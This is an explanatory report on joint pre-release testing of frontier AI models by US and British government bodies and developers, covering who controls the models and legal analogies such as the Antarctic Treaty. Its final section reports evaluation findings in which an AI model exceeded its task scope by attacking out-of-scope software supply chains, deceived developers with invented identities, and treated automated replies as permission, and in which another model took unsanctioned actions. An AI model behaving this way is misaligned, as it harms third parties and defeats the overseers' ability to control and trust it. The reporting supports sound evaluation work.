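# Joint evaluation of frontier AI models by developers and governments while control and ownership stay unsettled

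## The parties, the tests and the questions left open

On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI that let government scientists examine the developers' most capable models before public release. This is a form of joint evaluation, which means testing by or with a government body, with the developer's cooperation. Most joint evaluation is American or British, and nearly all of it is voluntary. The agreements don't settle whether developers or governments have the final say over the models.

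A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A developer that owns such a model mainly owns a file of weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when given a task, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it.

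### What each side gives and gets

If safeguards make a model refuse a task, testers cannot tell whether it could have done it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ordinary customers never see these versions. CAISI can test models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

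The government gets an early view of what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. The companies get feedback they can use to improve their products, and a single office in Washington to deal with. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the company's reasons for taking part and announces an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Microsoft mainly argues that a company cannot test for national-security risks alone, because governments hold the necessary knowledge, such as how a real cyberattack on infrastructure works. Microsoft and NIST also plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make a system misbehave. Microsoft compares this to stress-testing airbags and brakes. The company is explaining a decision that also helps its reputation,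 but its point about expertise is hard to dispute where the relevant facts are classified.

In its announcement, NIST mentioned no right for CAISI to delay or forbid a release, and no certificate or legal protection for a developer whose model does well. These omissions matter, but the announcement only summarises the agreements, which may include such terms. Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its own site by the following Monday and that the link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

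### Four questions inside the word "control"

Arguments about who controls a frontier model tend to conflate ownership, release, use and withdrawal. A different party may control each, and a testing agreement can affect one without affecting the others.

Ownership is the least contested issue at present. The developer holds the weights, its shareholders hold the company, and nothing NIST announced transfers either. A tester doesn't need to possess the weights, since it can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026 to set up a wider voluntary scheme for early government access, makes that access subject to protection of the developers' intellectual property (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Ownership means much less once a developer publishes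 its weights, because anyone able to download the model can test it without asking the developer. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The developer also decides whether to release a model, in law and mostly in practice. The same executive order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. A worrying test result therefore has no automatic consequence. CAISI can tell the company what it found, and the company can fix the fault, postpone the launch or go ahead.

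"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because a developer that knows the government is considering compulsion has a reason to volunteer that has little to do with the science of testing. One day before the May agreements, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, officials were emailing Meta, which had not signed an agreement, to press it to submit its models. The public record does not show how much the prospect of compulsion influenced Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

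The developer starts with more control over who may use a model and for what, because it writes the terms of use and trains the safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons for the US military. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label for vendors the military considers unsafe to rely on. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in early May. By then, Tom's Hardware noted, Anthropic had also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. One part of the government was testing the company's models with its help while another was trying to stop using them. This was possible only because permission to test a model is separate from permission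 to use it.

The US government has shown the most power in getting models withdrawn. A developer can immediately switch off a model that runs on machines it controls. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. There is no provision for such an order in NIST's account of the testing agreements, so the authority for it, whatever its exact basis, must come from outside them. Britain has no equivalent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law, along with statutory powers to obtain access to models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it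 nor any government can call back the copies.

In the United States, the developer makes the everyday decisions, but the government can intervene from outside the agreement, bluntly and at short notice. The published descriptions of the testing agreements do not assign anyone what economists and lawyers call residual control, the power to decide whatever an agreement does not cover.

### How the arrangements grew

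The American side began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, after which the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced the first agreements of this type, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each was a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work closely on these suggestions with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If that is right, either side could have stopped cooperating with little risk of a court intervening.

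The agreements remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's order, the policy that had produced them, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did not close the institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's tasks changed less than his language suggested. CAISI was to keep testing American models, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign systems and represent American interests against what Lutnick called burdensome regulation abroad.

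By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcement referred only to "previously announced partnerships", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identified as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The changes are not public, apart from the general features NIST attributed to CAISI's agreements as a group. The provision for classified testing goes beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick had assigned to CAISI a year earlier.

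CAISI also reported in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. Joint evaluation had become routine, but the total is weaker evidence about control, because NIST did not separate tests done before a release from tests done after one, or say how often a developer changed anything as a result.

Participation was wide but incomplete. In May, Tom's Hardware counted all five major American frontier developers as participants. In June, the New York Times, as reported by Reuters, counted Meta as a sixth and the only one without an agreement. Meta told Reuters it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. The two counts differ partly over which developers belong on the list. No rule settles this, which is a weakness of a voluntary system.

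In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported, and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nearly copies Lutnick's from 2025, with the new term substituted. By November the centre had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). As of May 2026 no statute had established the centre, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to do so. A cabinet secretary can therefore rename and redirect the government's signatory to these agreements by announcement.

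### Britain's access

Britain set up UK AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own to regulate, which puts UK AISI in a weaker position than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Voluntary agreements give it access to models before deployment, and its funding helps it make use of that access. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models.

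British access to new models also depends on Washington, as events in autumn 2026 showed. In September, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that it had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, it also wrote in the letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The two statements are compatible because a standing arrangement to test a company's models does not guarantee access to the next one.

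On October 12 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. When asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported this remark and his confidence that the tests would go ahead.

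### What makes this a standstill

In a standstill arrangement, parties with rival claims to ownership or authority agree to cooperate without conceding the other's claim or giving up their own. The term is an analyst's label. NIST refers to agreements, partnerships and collaborations, and its announcement mentions no clause that expressly reserves anybody's claims. The case for the label rests on how the parties behave. Developers give the American government access to their models but still decide when to release them. The government accepts that this access is voluntary but keeps its other powers, which it used against Anthropic, one of its testing partners, a month after announcing the renegotiated agreements. So far the dispute is over authority. It could extend to ownership, but the executive order treats the models as the developers' property.

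Under a licensing system, a developer needs the state's permission before releasing a model, and the state can refuse if the model fails a test. Compulsory testing alone is not licensing, because a law could require a company to submit a model for testing but still let the company decide whether to release it. American car safety is an intermediate case. The federal road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, so its tests feed into rules in a way that CAISI's do not.

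Nationalisation settles who controls a model by making the state the owner of the weights or the company. The state can then decide on release, use and withdrawal. It might still want outside testers, but it would no longer be negotiating with a separate owner for access.

No state takes part in a private audit. The developer hires or admits an outside assessor, whose influence comes from its reputation and from whatever the contract allows it to publish. The commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. An auditor may be as skilled as CAISI at finding a dangerous capability, but it will usually lack the classified knowledge that Microsoft cited as the reason for working with governments. The auditor also does not belong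 to an organisation that can order a model withdrawn. CAISI cannot give that order itself, but a developer that shows it an unreleased model is showing the model to part of a government that can.

Some proposals fall between these types. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu suggests placing federally funded research centres between the developers and the security agencies as assessors. Developers would not pay the centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision on which models count as frontier models under the June order. This would add an outside check on the government's testing, though not a private audit, and developers would still decide whether to release a model.

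## Clauses that let the parties cooperate without giving up their claims

Parties with rival claims to the same thing have a good reason not to cooperate over it, because a court or an opponent may later treat the cooperation as an admission. For example, a landowner who says nothing while a neighbour uses a disputed strip of garden can eventually lose it. Lawyers deal with this through a non-prejudice clause, under which nothing the parties do while cooperating strengthens or weakens anyone's legal claim.

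The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains an unusually thorough clause of this kind, so it is a useful standard for judging what President Trump reserved in Executive Order 14409 and what he left open. The comparison is only an analogy. Nothing suggests that the order's drafters had Antarctica in mind, and legal writers do not seem to have applied the treaty to AI testing.

### How the treaty froze the claims

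Seven of the countries that signed the treaty claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but each held that it had a "basis of claim", meaning grounds for claiming territory later. The United States and Russia still hold this position, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). Some of the twelve governments that signed would probably have refused if the treaty had ruled on ownership.

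Article IV therefore leaves the question of ownership unanswered. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the treaty renounces a claim that a party has already made (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961). Chile and Britain could both sign without giving up their overlapping claims. Signing does not renounce or reduce a party's basis for a future claim either, whether that basis comes from the state's own activities or those of its nationals. This protection mattered most to the two superpowers. Signing also does not affect a party's position on whether to recognise anyone else's claim. Japan could sign alongside Australia without recognising Australia's claim, and Australia could not cite Japan's signature as proof of recognition.

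The second paragraph of Article IV deals with what the parties do afterwards, which is the harder problem. In international law, a state can build up a title to territory by governing it while other states fail to object. Under Article IV, no act that takes place while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any right of sovereignty. A new research station therefore cannot give a country a claim or strengthen one it already has, and nobody can argue that a claimant lost its rights by tolerating foreigners on the land it claims. The paragraph also bans new claims, and the enlargement of existing ones, while the treaty is in force.

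With only the first paragraph, the signatories would have kept their claims but had a strong reason to spend the following decades collecting evidence for them. The second paragraph removed most of that incentive. Building a station can still gain a country influence, though not territory. A country that joined the treaty later gets a seat at the decision-making meetings only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, and the treaty gives a scientific station as an example of such research.

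### Inspection without an admission

Article VII gives every country with a seat at those meetings the right to appoint observers from among its own nationals. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment there, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they unload cargo or people. Countries may also observe from the air. Each party must give the others advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring for permitted purposes such as research.

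Without Article IV, a claimant would have found these terms very hard to accept. A state expects to decide who enters land it regards as its own. If Australia had let Soviet officials walk into an Australian station unannounced, other countries could have taken this as a sign that Australia did not really govern the place. The Soviet Union would have had the opposite worry, since asking Australia for permission would have looked like recognizing its claim. Article VII removes the need to ask, and Article IV prevents either country from drawing a legal conclusion from the visit. This explanation is an inference from how the two articles fit together, because the treaty does not record the negotiators' reasons.

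Article VIII supports the inference. If an inspector breaks a rule at a disputed station, deciding jurisdiction by territory would favour one claim over another. The signatories therefore based it on nationality, so observers, exchanged scientists and their staff answer only to their own country for what they do in the course of their work in Antarctica. The same sentence includes a non-prejudice clause that preserves the parties' positions on jurisdiction over everybody else. The drafters presumably did not want to rely on the general wording of Article IV where somebody might face arrest.

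### Provisional arrangements at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies a similar idea to neighbouring states that have not agreed on a maritime boundary. Article 74(3) covers exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast in which a state controls fishing and other resources. It requires the states to make "every effort" to reach practical provisional arrangements, and not to "jeopardize or hamper" the final agreement in the meantime (quoted in the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Report on the Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3)*). Any such arrangement is without prejudice to the eventual boundary. Article 83(3) imposes the same duties for the continental shelf, the seabed where much of the oil and gas lies.

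The sea rules, unlike the Antarctic ones, are meant to lead to a settlement of the dispute. *UNCLOS Article 83*, as posted by the Timorese research group La'o Hamutuk, requires states that cannot agree on a shelf boundary within a reasonable time to use the convention's procedures for settling disputes. The Antarctic Treaty has no such deadline, and a dispute under it can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. The sea rules are also vaguer about conduct, because the convention does not list the activities that would jeopardise a final agreement. BIICL set out to clarify what the duty to avoid such activities contains and how it applies.

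One type of provisional arrangement is the joint development zone, in which two governments share the oil and gas of a disputed area and postpone settling the boundary. Australia and newly independent East Timor created one under the Timor Sea Treaty of 2002, which gave East Timor 90 per cent of the petroleum production and Australia 10 per cent. Under the treaty's non-prejudice clause, both reserved their positions on the boundary, and neither could use anything done under the treaty to strengthen its case. Companies extracted gas from the zone for more than a decade, and both governments received revenue from it. In 2018 the two countries agreed on a permanent boundary that put the former zone on the Timorese side. East Timor's claim had survived, but by then the companhad extracted much of the gas. A non-prejudice clause can preserve a claim while the thing claimed loses its value, and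 AI models lose value much faster than gas fields do.

### What Executive Order 14409 reserves

The order of June 2, 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for testing models' cyber capabilities. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access to it before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government jointly choose to receive it early. Four provisions in the Federal Register text deal with the developer's and the government's rights and powers.

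Section 3(c) is the main reassurance for developers. Under it, nobody may read section 3, which contains the testing scheme, as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. But it does not forbid licensing. Congress could still create a licence by statute, and an agency could still rely on a power it holds under another law. Like the first paragraph of Article IV, section 3(c) controls how people may interpret the document without limiting what the parties may do outside it.

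Section 5(a)(i) preserves the government's existing powers by stating that the order does not "impair or otherwise affect" any authority that the law grants to a department, an agency or its head. Presidents routinely include this sentence in executive orders, so the drafters probably did not have AI developers in particular in mind. Agencies still kept whatever powers they already had over exports, procurement or military supplies, and the government's suspension order to Anthropic followed later that month. Under sections 3(c) and 5(a)(i), an official can tell a developer that the government has the power to block a release under another law, but not under the testing scheme.

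Section 5(c) of the executive order prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, its officials or any other person. A developer whose secrets leaked from a testing laboratory would need a separate contract or another statute to get a remedy. The Antarctic Treaty also lacks a court with automatic jurisdiction, but it creates obligations between its parties, who must keep seeking a peaceful settlement when they disagree. The executive order, by contrast, is a president's instruction to his own officials, and developers are not parties to it.

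Section 3(b)(ii) protects developers' property by making government access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use may turn out to be the most important, because they could stop an agency from applying what it learned in a security test to something else, such as a procurement dispute. But Trump left all of these terms to a framework that officials were to design with developers within 60 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in a client note soon after the order, advised developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and that federal systems holding such details could become targets for attackers.

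The table compares each part of Article IV with the nearest provision in the order.

| Antarctic Treaty, Article IV | Nearest provision in Executive Order 14409 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signing renounces no existing claim | Section 5(a)(i) preserves agencies' existing powers; section 3(b)(ii) calls for protection of developers' intellectual property | The government keeps its powers in full, while the developers' protection depends on terms still to be written |
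| Signing does not reduce a basis for a future claim | None, though section 5(a)(ii) preserves the White House budget office's role in legislative proposals | Congress may legislate at any time |
| Signing does not affect a party's view of another's claim | Section 3(c) denies that the testing scheme authorises licensing | No clause provides that a developer can take part without accepting the government's authority to review models |
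| Conduct during cooperation cannot support or undermine a claim | None | Either side may later cite tests, designations and habits of cooperation |
| No party makes new claims or enlarges old ones | None | Either side may ask for more control while testing continues |

### What each side can gain while cooperation lasts

The last two rows of the table matter most. The order has no counterpart to the second paragraph of Article IV, so both sides can improve their positions while they cooperate.

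One way the government could do so is through the designation itself. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order does not prevent another agency from later citing that decision as a reason to restrict exports of the model, or a member of Congress from citing it to support a licensing bill. The developer would have supplied the evidence for that decision voluntarily, under a scheme that does not authorise licensing.

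Habit can also weaken a party's claims, though more slowly. Ropes & Gray predicted that if most of the industry joined, the voluntary framework could become a de facto standard of care, the level of caution that others expect of a responsible company. Companies that stayed out might then face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. A developer that has submitted five models for review will find it awkward to argue that reviewing the sixth is unreasonable. States can gain territory in a similar way, through long practice and other states' silence. The Antarctic signatories blocked this in a single sentence, but the drafters of the American order did not attempt anything similar.

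The government is also using the models more. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum also covers work with industry on the security of data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing, research and technical support. An agency that depends on a model for its daily work has more reason to want a say in what happens to it. Dependence also helps the developer, since an agency will hesitate to punish a supplier it cannot easily replace.

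Developers can gain in other ways. During a test, a company can keep training its next model, signing up customers and learning from the testers' feedback which capabilities worry the government. It can also help choose the trusted partners. Ropes & Gray pointed out that this could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models early, and a developer that helps choose them gains commercial influence. The order would not prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights during testing, and publication would settle most practical questions about who controls the model.

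Because the order contains no freeze, the government can use a developer's cooperation both to act on a dangerous result and as evidence that it has authority over releases. The first use can be defended. The order was a quick response to models with new cyber capabilities, and a clause that barred officials from acting on what they learned would have defeated much of its purpose. That defense does not explain why cooperation should also count as evidence of authority.

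### The legal form of the testing agreements

Developers' separate agreements with CAISI could contain the protections that the order lacks. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do, and a spokesperson called the renegotiated versions "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The form of the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is less clear, because the government's announcement called them only "agreements". None of the texts appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them contains a non-prejudice clause.

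Britain has published more. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends by stating that it is voluntary, not legally binding and without prejudice to any binding agreements. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* has the same wording. Here "without prejudice" protects the parties' other contracts from the memorandum, which is a different function from the one it has in Antarctica. The British clause does not mention rival claims to authority over a model, perhaps because Britain has so far made no such claim.

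The most detailed of the three is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The parties are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC, the American company that includes Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the memorandum does not define priority or set a date by which access must begin.

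The agreement with Google DeepMind has a clause on public contracts similar to the second paragraph of Article IV. It says that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in any present or future competition for government business. Google therefore cannot cite its help with testing as a reason to win a contract, and rivals have less reason to complain that the government favours a partner. The two sides clearly knew how to stop cooperation from changing a party's position, but they did so for procurement, where competition law and unsuccessful bidders would have caused trouble, and not for control of the models.

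The British arrangements extend beyond these memoranda. The one with OpenAI refers to the company's "existing partnership" with UK AISI, which must rest on some earlier understanding. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum that provides for shared data and ideas, joint publications and joint work between the two teams, but does not include its text. Questions in Parliament have not cleared this up. A member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that it got to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of January 14, Narayan (2026) declined to comment on individual models because of commercial and security sensitivities. In a later answer on procurement, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) referred members to the government's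 website for the "full details" of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The website has the full OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda, but neither contains the working rules of a test.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, Britain had no remedy under its memorandum with the company, because the memorandum is not binding. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The same article mentions that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier and that Anthropic had given the institute a preview version of Mythos in April, so one missed test is weak evidence that voluntary access is collapsing.

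### Who owns results, tools and inventions

A joint test can produce several kinds of property: results, including scores and transcripts of what the model did; tools, such as test questions and the software that runs them; and occasionally an invention, such as a new method for detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The Antarctic Treaty's signatories avoided most arguments about ownership by agreeing in Article III to exchange scientific results and make them freely available, as far as was practicable. AI testers cannot share their results as freely, because a detailed record of how a model carried out a cyberattack may help someone repeat it.

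The published British memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no terms on who owns results or inventions. The American agreements are private, so their rules on ownership are unknown. These rules would matter for the datasets and testing procedures that Microsoft and NIST plan to develop together. If both contribute to a dataset, either might want to use it in ways the other dislikes. Microsoft could train a model to do well on it, which would make it useless as a test, and the government could use it to examine Microsoft's competitors.

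A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory does research with an outside partner. NIST's general template for these contracts gives an idea of how it handles such questions elsewhere. Under the template, neither side acquires rights to the other's "background inventions", broadly those that a party brings with it (NIST, 2018). The template also leaves in place existing law on classified information, communications with Congress and whistleblowing, so the contract does not override an employee's right to report wrongdoing. NIST still requires members of its AI Consortium, a wider group of organisations that collaborate on AI measurement and standards, to sign a CRADA.

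There is no evidence that the template governs CAISI's testing agreements, which officials describe as memoranda. Even if it did, its clause about inventions might not cover model weights, the most valuable asset involved, because developers normally keep weights secret rather than patent them. A testing agreement would need separate terms for the weights, the model's outputs and whatever the testers learn about the model's design.

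Software flaws are a harder case still. A model under test may find an unknown flaw in a widely used program that neither the developer nor the government owns. The program's maker would want to know about the flaw so it could fix it, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The June order also created a clearinghouse to validate vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs with help from industry, but the text in the Federal Register doesn't require anyone to send it flaws found during early access to a model. The NSA's director has a role in both schemes, which would make informal coordination easy, but developers still can't tell from this what will happen to their models' discoveries. Ropes & Gray also raised the concern that a court might later order companies that share vulnerability data to hand it over in a lawsuit.

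### Where the comparison with Antarctica fails

The parties to the Antarctic Treaty were all states, and none could legislate for another. An American developer, however, is subject to American law. It can withhold its next model or move some of its work abroad, but it cannot legislate. A reservation such as section 5(a)(i) therefore benefits the government much more than a similar clause would benefit a party to the Antarctic Treaty, because it preserves the government's powers over the developer. Britain's relationship with American developers is somewhat closer to the Antarctic case, since UK AISI cannot demand a model and the developers do not need its approval.

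The claims also differ in kind, because a company can own a model while a government regulates it, but Argentina and Britain cannot both be sovereign over the same stretch of ice. The dispute over AI is therefore easier to settle in principle. A settlement would have to divide up particular decisions, such as who may delay a release and on what evidence, but neither side would have to give up everything it claims.

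Antarctica also stays much the same while governments wait, so a claim that Norway preserved in 1959 covers the same land today. But a developer may replace a frontier model within months, and an agreement about the old model may not cover the new one. Waiting can favour either side. If models become more dangerous, the case for government control will probably get stronger, but by then developers may be so important to the economy and the armed forces that control is harder to impose.

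Inspecting a model also carries a risk that inspecting a polar station does not. Testers leave with knowledge of how the model behaves, and a careless laboratory could leak something the developer can never recover. Section 3(b)(ii) therefore has to deal with secrecy and intellectual property, whereas the Antarctic signatories could promise to publish their results.

These differences rule out copying all of Article IV, but part of it could carry over. A developer and a government could agree that the developer does not accept any duty to obtain permission by submitting a model for testing, and that the government does not give up any power to require access by accepting it voluntarily. They would have to make sure these terms did not prevent test results from being used as evidence of danger. Similarly, under the Antarctic Treaty, an observer who finds a military base can report it as a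 breach, but the discovery has no bearing on who owns the land. Article IV's ban on new claims would be much harder to adapt, because the government would in effect be promising not to regulate further, and no executive agency can make that promise on behalf of Congress.

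## How a joint test runs and what the tests have found

A joint test begins with the developer deciding when outsiders may see an unfinished model and which version they get, whatever rights the two sides reserve on paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because both the company and UK AISI have written about it. The American side is harder to follow because CAISI has described its methods only in general terms.

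### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to published report

OpenAI gave the earliest public warning about Astra on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal evaluations and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

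OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a web browser attack that the model built. The attack began when the browser opened a file, broke out of the sandbox (the isolated area where a browser runs untrusted code), and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

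UK AISI's pre-release test of Astra instead examined whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. The testers gave Astra a security test in a simulated environment and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the victims install the malicious code themselves. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

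Vague instructions cannot explain all of this. UK AISI rewrote them so that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% figure depends partly on how the testers chose to answer.

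The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. The institute still thinks Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 and 73. Both findings can be true because OpenAI sampled its own staff's coding work, in which serious misconduct is rare, while UK AISI placed the model in a situation where attacking was an obvious option and ran it without the classifiers that detect and block cyberattacks. A reader with only OpenAI's figures could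 reasonably have concluded that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor in every respect. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents in its assessment, and it acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to find failures that no previous model has shown.

Testers also have to choose between realism and safety. In an earlier cyber test, UK AISI gave AI agents (models that take many actions in a row on a computer) live internet access, so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. AISI described the behaviour it uncovered as "possible, sustained, and new", and some of the agents' actions affected real people and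 organisations. The Astra simulation touched no live systems, but it gave the model more chances to notice that it was in a simulation.

The classified settings and TRAINS Taskforce evaluators that NIST mentioned in May probably change what an American test can cover. A specialist from an intelligence agency could write a task based on a real attack that no company employee has heard of. Classification could also limit what the developer learns, because staff without security clearances could not see the details.

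OpenAI's memorandum with Britain left it free to release Astra, and it did so on September 3. In the system card, OpenAI emphasised new safeguards, including stronger resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. It also added automatic monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. UK AISI agreed that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the attacks it had seen, but warned that sandboxes and monitoring might also be necessary and could become less reliable as models improve. AISI published its findings on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

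### When a finding leads to a repair

A joint test has the most visible effect when it uncovers a flaw that the developer can fix. In July 2025, CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI's team had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the test in unusual detail.

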